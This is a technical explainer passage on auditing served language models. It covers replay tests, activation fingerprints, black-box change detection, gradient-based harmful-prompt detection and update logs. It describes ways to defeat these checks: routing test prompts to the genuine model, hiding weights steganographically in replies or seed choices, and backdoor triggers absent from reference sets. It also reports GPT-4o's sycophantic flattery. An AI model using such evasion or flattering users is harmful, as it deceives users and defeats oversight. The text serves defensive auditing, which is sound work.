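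Even an honest server won't match the trusted copy exactly, because computers round after each addition and the order of the additions affects the result. With four significant digits, (1000 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 1000, because each 0.4 is rounded away, but 1000 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 1001. The order can depend on the type of GPU, the software, and how many other requests are in the batch. In models that send each token through only a few of their subnetworks, known as experts, the other requests can also affect which experts a token reaches. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt on a large Qwen model gave 80 different replies, although the software always picked the highest-scoring token. Special routines can remove most of these differences on fixed hardware, so that replay only has to check whether the outputs are equal. Providers with several kinds of GPU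 need a statistical test.

The test for tokens, Token-DiFR, uses the random seed. Many servers, including those that run vLLM, sample by adding T gᵢ to each token's logit zᵢ, where T is the temperature and gᵢ is a random number, and choosing the token with the highest total. Someone who knows the seed and the sampling code can generate the same random numbers and use the trusted copy to recompute the totals. The score for a served token is the highest recomputed total minus the served token's recomputed total, up to a fixed maximum.

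Take the earlier toy vocabulary with logits 3, 2 and 0, a temperature of 1, and random numbers 0.2, 1.1 and 0.4:

| Token | Logit | Random number | Total | Score if the server chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 0 |
| Second | 2 | 1.1 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| Third | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.8 |

An honest server with slightly different rounding might compute logits of 2.94 and 2.05 for the first two tokens. The second token would then win by 3.15 to 3.14, so a score of 0.1 is not suspicious. Rounding could hardly explain a score of 2.8. In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Most tokens therefore provide no evidence of small changes to the model, so the verifier has to average scores over hundreds or thousands of tokens.

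### Setting the threshold

The verifier first collects scores from servers known to be honest and uses them to set a threshold above which an average is suspicious. With 1,000 honest batches, a threshold that only ten of them exceed gives a false positive rate of about 1%.

The results depend heavily on which servers are treated as honest. Karvonen and colleagues ran a 30-billion-weight Qwen model with Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM, without changing the weights or their precision. The average score was 0.06, slightly higher than the 0.05 they measured after rounding the weights to four bits. They left these runs out of the main baseline because including them would have hidden real faults. That is reasonable, but it means someone has to decide which differences are acceptable before the statistics are useful. For practical use, they suggest the simpler method of picking one reference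 implementation, making a small change that the operator is willing to tolerate, and flagging anything that deviates more.

If the seed isn't available, the verifier can average the log probabilities that the trusted copy assigns to the served tokens. This test needed roughly five to ten times as many samples as Token-DiFR to detect some faults, including quantisation. It is also easy to evade. When the researchers rounded a model's weights and then adjusted its temperature to restore the average log probability, the test did little better than chance, while Token-DiFR still worked.

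The check needs no seed at temperature zero, because the server always picks the token with the highest logit. In November 2025 Karvonen and colleagues used this to audit five companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, with about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's scores were consistent with 16-bit weights, and SiliconFlow's with the 8-bit weights it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra deviated more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older system prompt and chat template (the format that marks who is speaking), which probably explains much of the difference. A high score can therefore have causes other than wrong weights, and a dishonest provider could get a low score by running the proper model only for requests at temperature zero.

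Replay requires the weights, so customers of a closed model have to use statistical tests on its outputs. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that one such test found 11 of 31 commercial Llama services inconsistent with the published weights.

### Comparing activations

A difference in the weights changes the activations a little even when the chosen token stays the same, so comparing activations reveals it much sooner than comparing tokens. Sending whole activation vectors would take a lot of bandwidth, so in Activation-DiFR the server multiplies each vector a by a random matrix P and sends only the short result f = Pa. The trusted copy computes its own f̂ with the same matrix, and the distance |f − f̂| is the score. Random projections roughly preserve the distances between vectors, so eight or 32 numbers can replace several thousand.

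The results below are for the 30-billion-weight Qwen model, the hardest of the three that Karvonen and colleagues tested. The last column covers only thresholds with fewer than 1% false positives, and is rescaled so that guessing still gives about 0.5.

| Fault | Compared | Tokens | AUROC | AUROC below 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | Tokens | 300 | 0.999 | 0.977 |
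| Weights rounded to 4 bits | Activations | 2 | 0.9997 | 0.985 |
| KV cache rounded to 8 bits | Tokens | 3,000 | 0.998 | 0.930 |
| KV cache rounded to 8 bits | Activations | 16 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | Tokens | 10,000 | 0.769 | 0.498 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | Activations | 16 | 0.876 | 0.507 |
| Wrong seed | Tokens | 100 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Wrong seed | Activations | 16 | 0.867 | 0.506 |

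The paper's headline result is that two tokens are enough for an AUROC above 0.999 on 4-bit weights. The last column is more relevant to a company that can tolerate few false alarms. The figure there is 0.985 for two tokens and 1.000 for four.

The seed has no effect on the activations for a given text, so the 0.867 in the last row can't come from detecting a wrong seed. The classifier probably learned to recognise the hardware, because the honest runs came from several GPU setups and the faulty ones from only one. The last column removes this effect. At a low false positive rate, token scores averaged in the standard way detected the small temperature change no better than guessing. They did better when the verifier used the same type of GPU and software as the provider.

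*TOPLOC* (2025), an earlier activation method, encodes the 128 largest values in the last layer, with their positions, as the coefficients of a polynomial. This takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about eight bytes per token, compared with 8,192 bytes per token for a full vector of 4,096 two-byte numbers. The paper reports 100% accuracy and no false positives in detecting changes to the model, prompt or precision. Karvonen and colleagues dispute the claim about precision, writing that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models fails on small deviations such as quantisation.

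Their own comparison fits a separate classifier to each method's scores, so it doesn't depend on that threshold. When provider and verifier used the same GPU type, Activation-DiFR needed 0.28 bytes per token and TOPLOC needed 0.56 to detect the 8-bit KV cache with an AUROC of at least 0.999 at false-positive rates below 1%. With different GPU types, they needed 7.25 and 32 bytes respectively. Activation-DiFR's developers ran the comparison, but their method needed less data than TOPLOC in every setting they reported.

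TOPLOC has seen practical use. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes the training of a model with text generated on computers that the project didn't control. Validators check the work up to 100 times as fast as the contributors produce it, and can speed things up further by checking random batches. Contributors earn a reward for valid work and pay a penalty for invalid work. Since they can't know which batches will be checked, cheating on any of them is risky. (How many requests an ordinary operator should replay is a question of cost, and comes later.)

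A provider could write any text it likes, run the correct model over it, and send valid activation fingerprints. This wouldn't save money, because the provider would still have to run the correct model, so fingerprints are a good defence against substituting a cheaper one. To check that the model chose the words, the verifier also needs the token test and the seed.

Other methods differ in what the verifier compares or recomputes. *IMMACULATE* (2026) measures the distance between logits and tests whether this can reveal 8-bit rounding or the replacement of a 70-billion-weight Llama model with an 8-billion-weight one. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the provider records the activations at the boundaries between blocks of layers, and the client recomputes only selected blocks inside a TEE.

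Cryptographic proofs can avoid the rerun, but Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with seven billion weights. At that speed, the proof for a 400-token reply would take about 12 days. Baser and colleagues propose a method that needs much less computation. The server publishes a short commitment to its activations, which it can't change afterwards, and then answers challenges about selected layers. On LLaMA2, this added 0.97% to the server's time, and verification took 0.12% of the inference time. The commitment is cryptographically secure, but the chance of catching a wrong answer depends on which points the verifier challenges.

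### Weights hidden in replies

An intruder who copies 140 gigabytes to an unfamiliar address will probably show up in network records. One who controls the model server can attract less notice by hiding the weights in ordinary replies to an accomplice posing as a customer. Hiding a message in harmless-looking data is called steganography, and Rinberg and colleagues study how far replay can limit it.

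In their threat model, the intruder can alter every reply before it leaves the server, and the accomplice can send any prompt. A separate machine logs all inputs, outputs and seeds. An isolated verification server then reruns a random sample using the token test described above.

The test limits the leak because an intruder who wants to avoid detection can send information only by choosing among the tokens the test accepts. If it accepts two tokens at a position, the intruder can send one to mean 0 and the other to mean 1, which conveys one bit. In general, a position with n acceptable tokens carries at most log₂ n bits. With no check and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the limit is about 17 bits per token, or 17,000 bits for a reply of 1,000 tokens. The researchers found that rounding leaves more than one acceptable token at only about 2% of positions. If there are two options at each of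 these, the same reply can carry at most about 20 bits.

The measured limit is less strict than this, partly because the likelihood score gave about 0.1% of honestly sampled tokens the most suspicious rating possible. Rinberg and colleagues therefore also check a token's rank among the raw logits. They classify an unlikely token as suspicious if it ranks near the top and as dangerous if it ranks further down. On the 30-billion-weight Qwen model, with replies to 500 ordinary prompts, the method kept the leak below 0.5% of what an unchecked server could send. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model through about a terabyte of outgoing text a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

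The false positive rate is uncertain, because the abstract gives it as below 10⁻² and the list of contributions gives it as 10⁻²%, which is a hundred times lower. If the rate applies to single tokens, the first figure means about four false flags in every 400-token reply, and the second means one in every 25 such replies.

A limit of 0.5% also protects large models much better than small ones. Half a percent of a terabyte a day is five gigabytes, enough to steal a small model or the travel company's adapter in one day. The measurements used ordinary prompts, and the paper does not establish how many more choices an attacker could create with carefully designed prompts. Neither this study nor *DiFR* tested speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation in which a small model proposes tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. Replaying it would require extra records and a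 modified test.

The guarantee also assumes that the verification server runs the right code and does not leak the weights. This is easier to arrange than for the main servers, because the verification server can be slow, simple and almost disconnected from the network, and could run in a TEE. The log must contain every reply exactly as it was sent. The intruder must not be able to predict or influence which replies the verifier samples, or they could hide data in the others. The threat model excludes timing and other side channels.

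The last assumption, stated in the appendix, is that no adversary can choose or influence the seed, although the threat model in the main text allows outside attackers to control it. An intruder who can try 1,024 seeds for each reply can pick one whose genuine output happens to encode the desired ten bits, and every token passes the test because the model really did generate it. An operator who wants the guarantee should follow the appendix, and derive the random numbers from the seed and a secret key. Customers could then still supply a seed, but they couldn't predict what it would produce.

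## Detecting changes in behaviour from outputs

Suppose the travel company has stopped running its own model and now pays for a closed one through an API, so it can no longer replay requests. The provider promises a fixed version, but it could install new weights, round the old ones or edit a system prompt without telling anybody. The company can still ask the model the same questions every week and compare the answers.

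To detect changes in a model's behaviour from its outputs, a company needs a reference set, which is a fixed list of prompts with recorded outputs. Because sampling is random, the company sends each prompt many times with the same settings and records how often each output occurs. Later it repeats the queries and tests whether the new outputs differ from the recorded ones by more than chance would explain.

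### Measuring a difference

Suppose one prompt is "Can I change my ticket?", and in the first round 90 of 100 replies begin with "Yes" and ten with "Sure". A month later the counts are 80 and 20. In a permutation test, the company's software randomly splits all 200 replies into two groups of 100 and records the difference in the number of "Yes" replies. It repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of splits with a difference at least as large as the real one, here roughly 7%. Many analysts accept only values below 5% as evidence of a change, so the company would need more replies.

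A p-value doesn't measure how large the change is. A common measure of size is KL divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here P is the old distribution, Q is the new one, and the sum runs over the possible tokens. If the true probabilities go from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is

0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.106 − 0.069 = 0.037.

The result is in nats and is zero only if the distributions are identical. Swapping P and Q gives 0.044, so the company has to use the same order every time.

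If the new distribution is in force, each reply adds an average of 0.044 nats to the evidence for it over the old one. Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to 3.0 nats, so the company needs nearly 70 replies to reach them, even if it knows both distributions exactly. A customer whose API returns log probabilities can see the fall from 0.9 to 0.8 in a single reply, apart from numerical noise.

KL divergence is awkward to estimate from text. If a token from the first round happens not to occur in the second, its estimated new probability is zero, which makes the estimated divergence infinite. The audit methods described below therefore use other measures.

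A company that repeats the comparison every day also has to decide when to raise an alarm, because a small lasting change may never produce one dramatic reading. The cumulative-sum alarm, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up the excess over several days:

C_t = max(0, C_(t−1) + d_t − k)

In this formula d_t is the reading on day t, for example the KL divergence from the original baseline. The allowance k should be higher than the usual reading from an unchanged model, which is above zero because the samples are finite. With k = 0.02, a starting value of zero and an alarm level of 0.05, five readings might go as follows:

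| Day | Reading | Reading minus k | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The low reading on day 2 returns the sum to zero. The alarm goes off on day 5, although no single reading reached 0.05. Comparing every reading with the same baseline helps, because a monitor that compares each day only with the day before can miss a change that arrives in many small steps.

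### Five tests for an API customer

Researchers usually try these tests on "endpoints", here meaning particular models served by particular providers. The request counts below are for one check and exclude the baseline.

| Test | Access needed | Requests per check | Changes detected | Changes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Text | 1,000 (100 questions, ten times each) | Removal of about 6% of the weights | Smaller changes, and any that leave the marks the same |
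| Model equality testing | Text, plus earlier outputs or a reference copy | About 250 (25 prompts, ten times each) | Quantisation, watermarks | Most small changes; weak on 16-bit conversion |
| Rank-based uniformity test | Text, plus the weights on a local machine | 100, with 10,000 local replies | Hidden jailbreak prompts, fine-tuning, a different model, many 4-bit versions | 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral |
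| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities | 10 | One step of ordinary fine-tuning | Very small adapter updates; changes after the first token |
| Border inputs (February 2026) | Text and control of the temperature | 15, after a search for prompts | One step of ordinary fine-tuning | Endpoints with no suitable prompts; changes after the first token |

A benchmark is a set of questions with known answers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 multiple-choice questions on abstract algebra as its example. Each answer is marked only right or wrong, so a changed model that gets the same questions right will appear unchanged. Frequent runs are also expensive. DailyBench tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

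In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compare the text of two sets of replies. They measure the similarity of two replies by the share of positions at which their characters agree. The test adds the average similarity within each set and subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets. If replies agree at 60% of positions within each set and at 50% between sets, the result is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.2. For two sets from the same model, it should be close to zero. With about ten samples per prompt, Gao and colleagues report a median power (the probability of detecting a change that is present) of 77.4% over a range of alterations. Using this test, they found 11 of 31 Llama services inconsistent with the published weights.

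Comparing characters makes the test sensitive to trivial differences too. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applied the test to a Mistral model on Hugging Face's service and found a difference in every trial. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each reply, which moved every character by one position. Restoring the space lowered the detection rate to 21%, close to the 14% for the genuine model on another local GPU.

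One test sends 100 everyday prompts to the API, once each, and has a local copy of the model answer each prompt 100 times. It scores every reply by how far down the local model's list of likely tokens the reply's tokens fall, then records where the API's reply places among the local ones. If the API serves the same model, its reply is equally likely to land in any position, so the 100 positions should spread evenly. Because the prompts look like normal traffic and each arrives only once, a dishonest provider would find it hard to recognise them and route them to the proper model.

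Zhu and colleagues measured performance by replacing anything from none to all of the replies and averaging the power over these shares. Their test scored between 0.86 and 0.90 against hidden jailbreak prompts, and between 0.39 and 0.64 against 4-bit versions of three models. None of the three methods they tried scored above 0.09 on the 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, which is close to no detection. At the nominal false positive rate of 5% they used, a test unable to detect any change would score about 0.05. The 8-bit models may behave almost exactly like the originals, at least in replies of 30 tokens.

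Log-probability tracking is more sensitive, for the reason given in the "Yes" and "Sure" example. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", ask for one token, and record the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. They send the prompt ten times and average each token's log probabilities to reduce the effect of rounding differences. The test statistic is the mean absolute difference from the baseline averages. If three tokens move from −0.50, −1.20 and −2.40 to −0.53, −1.14 and −2.43, the statistic is (0.03 + 0.06 + 0.03)/3 = 0.04. They then use a permutation test to check whether 0.04 is large compared with the noise.

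They tested this on 58 altered versions of each of five small open models. Tracking could reliably detect the removal of 0.1% of the weights, while model equality testing could do so only when half were removed. Across all alterations, tracking had an AUROC of 0.915, against 0.878 for the benchmark and 0.670 for model equality testing. The error ranges for tracking and the benchmark overlap, so tracking's advantage over the benchmark is clearest for small changes.

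Every method had more difficulty detecting adapter training than full fine-tuning. One step of adapter training moved the weights about 3,000 times less than one step of full fine-tuning. However, these results come from tiny amounts of training at a low learning rate. Zhu and colleagues trained adapters on 500 examples at a learning rate 100 times higher, and their less sensitive test detected the change within the first pass through the data.

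Chauvin and colleagues also queried 189 live endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. Nobody has confirmed any of the 37. The researchers had asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't answer and two declined to give details, although one of those two, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. The method can't distinguish new weights from new GPU software. In one case the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which probably reflects a superficial change in the tokeniser.

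The main obstacle is access, because only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. A provider could also shorten its answers by making the end-of-reply token more likely, without affecting the first token. And if an API calculates log probabilities before sampling, they will look normal even when the sampling code is broken.

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) get nearly the same sensitivity from text alone by using border inputs, which are prompts where the two most likely tokens are nearly tied. Suppose an update raises one of two tied logits by 0.01. At temperature 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 50.2%, a change too small to notice. At temperature 0.01 it rises to 73%, and at 0.001 to more than 99.99%. If one token's logit had been higher by 1 before the update,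 the same shift would have made no visible difference at low temperature.

To find border inputs, the researchers send short random prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those that produce more than one answer. They record 50 answers to each of five border inputs, and later check each input with three new requests. Three answers are so few that an input with two evenly tied tokens will give the same answer all three times in a quarter of checks, even if nothing has changed. The researchers therefore average over the five inputs, and on live services they counted only shifts that lasted at least four days.

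In tests on nine open models, the method reached an AUROC of 0.9 with hourly checks costing about $2.20 a year. The next-best text-only test reached 0.61 at the same price. Over 23 days on 53 live endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues found eight changes. One matches a public announcement by the provider Together AI that it was redirecting requests for a Mistral model with seven billion weights to a different model with 14 billion. A wider search found border inputs on up to 78% of 131 endpoints. It failed on two services that hide the model's reasoning, because this also hides the first token. Border inputs for one model rarely work for another, so the customer has to search again after a real change.

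### When "no change" is a range

Most of these tests check whether two distributions are identical. That suits a customer comparing an endpoint with its own past outputs, but it is too strict for an auditor comparing the endpoint with published weights. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that honest providers serve the same model with different temperatures, sampling cut-offs, default system prompts and repetition penalties, usually without documenting them. A fair test therefore has to accept any of the many distributions an honest endpoint could produce.

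Qwen's developer seems to apply a penalty of about 1.5 on its own endpoint to tokens that have already appeared in a reply. When Mei and colleagues did not treat such penalties as legitimate, their test flagged this endpoint in 27% of audits with short replies.

Their method looks for partial substitution, where a provider answers perhaps one request in ten with a cheaper model. The auditor needs the claimed model's weights but only text from the API. For each reply, the auditor's copy computes

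z = (observed surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation,

where the surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, added up over the reply. A provider's choice of settings tends to shift the scores of all replies together. The software finds the temperature at which the scores add up as nearly as possible to zero, which removes most of that shift, and counts the replies whose score is still above 3. To set the limit, the auditor applies the same procedure to local replies under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. For each one, the auditor finds a count that at most 5% of honest audits exceed, and adopts the highest of these counts.

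For short replies from Qwen3.8-27B, the limit was seven values above 3 in 200 replies, so the test raises an alarm at eight. If the provider substitutes 10% of replies, about 20 of the 200 come from the other model. If that model writes much like the claimed one, the total above 3 can easily stay below eight.

On 26 honest endpoints, 17 serving Qwen3.8-27B and nine serving Gemma-4-31B-it, the test's false positive rate was at most 6.9%. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, its power was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and test setting. In the other three, the substitute was the previous Qwen release of the same size, and the power was 0.33 and 0.42 for short replies and 0.00 for long replies from one deployment. In that last case, the power stayed at or below 0.07 even with 25% substitution and 400 requests.

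Mei and colleagues adapted the rank-based test and model equality testing to the same range of legitimate settings, and neither detected 10% substitution at all in the main comparison. They ran this comparison to support their own method, but the result is plausible because both tests react to shifts that the wider range permits. An auditor who accepts any reasonable temperature can't use API-TAIL to detect that a provider changed the temperature. Endpoints with 4-bit floating-point weights almost always passed the test with short replies, and those serving Qwen also passed with long ones.

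The "honest" label is also uncertain. The researchers classified endpoints by their advertised precision, documentation and a short check of whether they obeyed the temperature setting. They couldn't inspect the weights, so if one of the 26 secretly substituted a few replies and passed, they would have counted that as a correct result.

### Two changes that monitoring caught late

The three faults described earlier reached Anthropic's customers despite its benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks and trial releases to small groups. The routing fault began on 5 August 2025, and the two token-selection faults followed on 25 and 26 August. Users complained from early August, but at first their reports looked like normal variation in feedback. Anthropic opened an investigation in late August and made its first fixes on 2 and 4 September.

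The evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and can still get the right final answer. The evaluations were also noisy. Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems to catch problems such as the routing fault. Even a sensitive evaluation on a separate test server would miss that fault, because its requests would not pass through the faulty router.

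Even on the live service, the fault would have been hard to detect at first with a small reference set. When it affected 0.8% of requests, a test of 200 independent requests would have included fewer than two misrouted ones on average, and a fifth of such tests would have included none. At the peak of 16%, about 32 of the 200 would have gone to the wrong servers.

The complaints did contain the signal, but they were confusing. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one misrouted message, and symptoms varied between platforms. Anthropic used a rollback to fix the fault in its fast token-picking routine for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September, but *Model output quality* (2025), its public incident log, did not add Opus 3 to the affected models until 12 September. A workaround had hidden this fault since December 2024, until engineers removed the workaround because they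 believed they had fixed the cause.

One of the faults put Thai characters in English answers. A much simpler check could have caught it without statistics, and Anthropic has added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model that ChatGPT used at the time. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. A two-sample test would have found a difference between the versions, but OpenAI would have learned nothing new from it because it had changed the model deliberately.

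Before the launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations and A/B tests generally looked good. In the A/B tests, the company gave the new version to a small number of users and compared ratings and usage. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time, but its release process didn't test for it. The company trusted the users' reactions over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

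User ratings were an especially poor guide here because people often like agreeable answers, and because OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the update's training as a reward. A model trained partly on user approval is likely to score well when users rate it. OpenAI also thinks the added reward weakened the main signal that had held sycophancy in check.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday OpenAI could see from feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since added sycophancy evaluations to its release process and committed to blocking a launch over behavioural problems, even when the evidence is only qualitative.

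### From a difference to a harm

A small p-value is evidence that two sets of outputs differ, but the difference may not matter, because with enough data almost any difference becomes statistically significant. If the booking assistant began 90% of its replies with "Yes" before an update and 89.5% afterwards, customers wouldn't care, but the change would be statistically significant with 100,000 replies from each version.

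To find out whether an update did damage, the company needs to test it on tasks from its own business and define failure beforehand. It could take 500 booking requests with known correct answers and compare how the old and new versions handle each one. Suppose only the old version succeeds on 21 requests, only the new one succeeds on nine, and both succeed or both fail on the other 470. If neither version were better, a split at least this favourable to the old one would occur about 2% of the time. The net loss is 12 requests in 500, or 2.4%. The company would probably act on that loss if the failures were wrong travel dates, but not if they were missing greetings.

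This comparison needs the old version's answers, which the company should store in advance because the provider may withdraw that version without notice. The comparison also takes much more work than sending the letter "x". Chauvin and colleagues recommend using log-probability tracking as a cheap first check that triggers a fuller investigation. That investigation can still miss problems, as happened with the sycophantic update, because a task evaluation measures only the failures that somebody thought to include. People should therefore also read a sample of the new answers.

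### Rare inputs

Suppose somebody has trained a backdoor into the provider's model, so that it sends customers to a fraudulent payment page whenever a message contains a certain booking code. If none of the 200 prompts in the reference set contains the code, the replies may look the same as before. Sending each prompt a thousand times would not help, because none of them triggers the backdoor.

The same applies to substitution. Zhu and colleagues describe a provider that uses the altered model with probability q(x), which depends on the prompt x. A test that compares replies can detect the substitution only if it includes prompts for which q(x) is above zero.

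If a fraction f of ordinary prompts produces the altered behaviour, a reference set of n randomly chosen prompts contains none of them with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. If f is one in 1,000 and n is 200, that probability is 82%. For a 95% chance of including at least one, the company needs about 3/f prompts, which is 3,000 if f is one in 1,000 and three million if f is one in a million. Adding new prompts from live traffic helps with uncommon requests, but not with a trigger that an attacker chose because ordinary customers never type it.

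Very sensitive tests can detect such a backdoor indirectly, because training on one kind of text usually shifts a model's outputs on other kinds slightly. Log-probability tracking detected a single step of fine-tuning on general conversations using only the letter "x" as a prompt. Such a test would not reveal the trigger, but it would give the company a reason to ask the provider what had changed. The next section considers whether some changes are too small for any test to detect.

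Even this fails if the provider's software loads the altered weights only when the booking code appears, because "x" still goes to the original model. A dishonest provider could also recognise the fixed prompts and send them to the original model. The company can make that harder by adding new prompts that resemble its customers' requests, while keeping the fixed ones for comparison over time.

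## Gradients and models that keep learning after release

The checks described so far compare a model with a fixed original, which is harder when the model is supposed to change. Suppose the travel company goes back to running its own booking assistant and lets it learn from each day's conversations. The weights now differ from the approved copy every morning, so a mismatched hash no longer means something is wrong. But training also produces gradients, a signal that a frozen model lacks.

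Deployed systems produce gradients in three main ways. In a fine-tuning service, a customer uploads examples and the provider trains an adapter or a copy of the model on them. In federated learning, many devices train on their own data and send only the resulting weight changes to a server, which averages them. In online learning, the operator keeps training the model on live traffic. A full gradient has one number for each weight, so a model with seven billion weights produces 14 gigabytes per step at two bytes per number. Operators therefore tend to log summaries, such as the gradient's length and the loss for each batch.

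For a frozen model, a monitor has to compute the gradient separately by running the prompt through the model, calculating a chosen loss, and working backwards through the layers. As a rule of thumb, the forward pass takes about two operations per weight for each token and the backward pass about four. The timetable request logged earlier had 2,914 input tokens and 46 output tokens, so a separate gradient check on its prompt would need almost three times as much computation as the request itself. The check also has to hold every layer's activations in memory until the backward pass reaches them, whereas a linear probe needs neither the extra passes nor this memory.

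### Gradients as a sign of a harmful prompt

*GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the extra work is worthwhile. The researchers paired each prompt with the one-word reply "Sure" and computed the gradient of the model's ordinary training loss, which is high when the model assigns that reply a low probability. The gradient shows how the weights would have to change to make "Sure" more likely. For a harmful prompt, that means undoing some of the model's training to refuse, so the researchers expected harmful prompts to produce similar gradients.

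They split the gradient of the seven-billion-weight Llama-2 into about 2.5 million slices, each a row or column, and used only two harmful and two harmless reference prompts to find slices that separated the two kinds. For each slice, they averaged the harmful prompts' gradients and measured the cosine similarity between that average and each prompt's gradient. They kept a slice if the average similarity was more than 1 higher for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. Since cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, the harmless gradients in those slices had to point away from the harmful ones on average. About 200,000 slices passed. A new prompt's score is its average similarity over these slices.

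The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful prompts that the detector flags. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing would score about 0.44 on XSTest, where 200 of the 450 prompts are unsafe.

| Detector | ToxicChat (real user prompts) | XSTest (purpose-written prompts) |
|---|---|---|
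| Perspective API | 0.487 | 0.713 |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 0.604 | 0.779 |
| Llama Guard, a fine-tuned Llama-2 | 0.635 | 0.889 |
| GradSafe | 0.755 | 0.936 |

On ToxicChat, GradSafe did best without any fine-tuning, but at its chosen threshold it missed a third of the toxic prompts, and a quarter of the prompts it flagged were not toxic. GPT-4 did slightly better than GradSafe on XSTest when simply asked whether a prompt was safe.

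The method depends on the model's safety training. Its XSTest score fell to 0.574 on the version of Llama-2 without that training, so an attacker who fine-tuned away a model's refusals would probably disable the detector too. Replacing the reply "Sure" with the neutral "I" also lowered the score, to 0.687. These results come from one old model, but researchers still use the method for comparison. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) re-implemented it for models that also process images.

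Xie and colleagues also suggest screening the examples that customers upload for fine-tuning, because a small number of harmful prompts with compliant answers can undo a model's safety training. The detector's computation is easier to justify here because fine-tuning already requires backward passes. But training software normally adds up the gradients of a whole batch, while the detector needs a separate gradient for each example, computed with "Sure" in place of the customer's answer. The experiments tested individual prompts, not uploaded training sets, so the evidence for this use is indirect.

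In federated learning, the server can look for poisoned updates by comparing the weight changes that devices send. If it averages updates from 100 phones, one attacker can multiply an update by 100 and impose it on the shared model. A limit on the length of each update prevents this, but not a patient attacker who sends updates of normal length for weeks. An unusual direction is also ambiguous, because the only customer who writes in Hungarian will send unusual updates too. And if the system encrypts individual updates so that the server learns only their sum, the server cannot compare them at all. (Such encryption has a purpose, since gradients can leak training data, as the section on privacy explains.)

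### A log for a model that updates itself

Banks and other regulated firms usually have a model reviewed before they use it, on the assumption that it will stay the same once in use. *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (Nagaraj, 2026) proposes a log for models that change their own weights. The log combines a hash chain with a rule for deciding which changes to record.

The chain starts with h₀ = Hash(W₀), where W₀ stands for the approved weights. After update t, the software computes

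h_t = Hash(W_t, h_(t−1), Hash(B_t)),

where W_t is the new set of weights and B_t is the batch of training data. As with the hash chains described earlier, an outside reviewer who has saved the latest hash can detect a change to any earlier entry. Nagaraj built a chain of ten updates and altered the weights at step 3 by 0.01. All eight hashes from step 3 onwards changed.

To check the chain, however, the reviewer needs the data that went into it, including the full weights. Checking 1,000 updates of a 140-gigabyte model would therefore require 140 terabytes of saved weights. If the software hashed the weights first and put only that short hash into the chain, the reviewer could check the order of events from the hashes and ask for the full weights only at suspicious points. Training only a small adapter would also reduce the storage. In either case, the reviewer would need further evidence,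 such as attestation of the training run, to show that the records were true when the company made them.

After each update, the logging software runs a set of reference prompts and sums the KL divergences between the model's previous output distributions and its new ones. It adds this sum, δ_t, to a running total and writes a log entry when the total has grown by more than a threshold ε since the last entry. Each entry contains the hash, the time, the total and other summaries such as a cumulative-sum alarm.

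Nagaraj tested the rule on three simulated models over 500 steps with ε = 0.005. The slow learner produced 29 entries, about one every 17 steps, and the fast learner produced 128, about one every four. The fast learner's learning rate was ten times as high, but it produced only 4.4 times as many entries. The static model produced none, almost by definition, since a model that doesn't change has no divergence to add up. In practice, an empty log could also mean that the logger has failed, so the company would still need the regular short entries recommended earlier.

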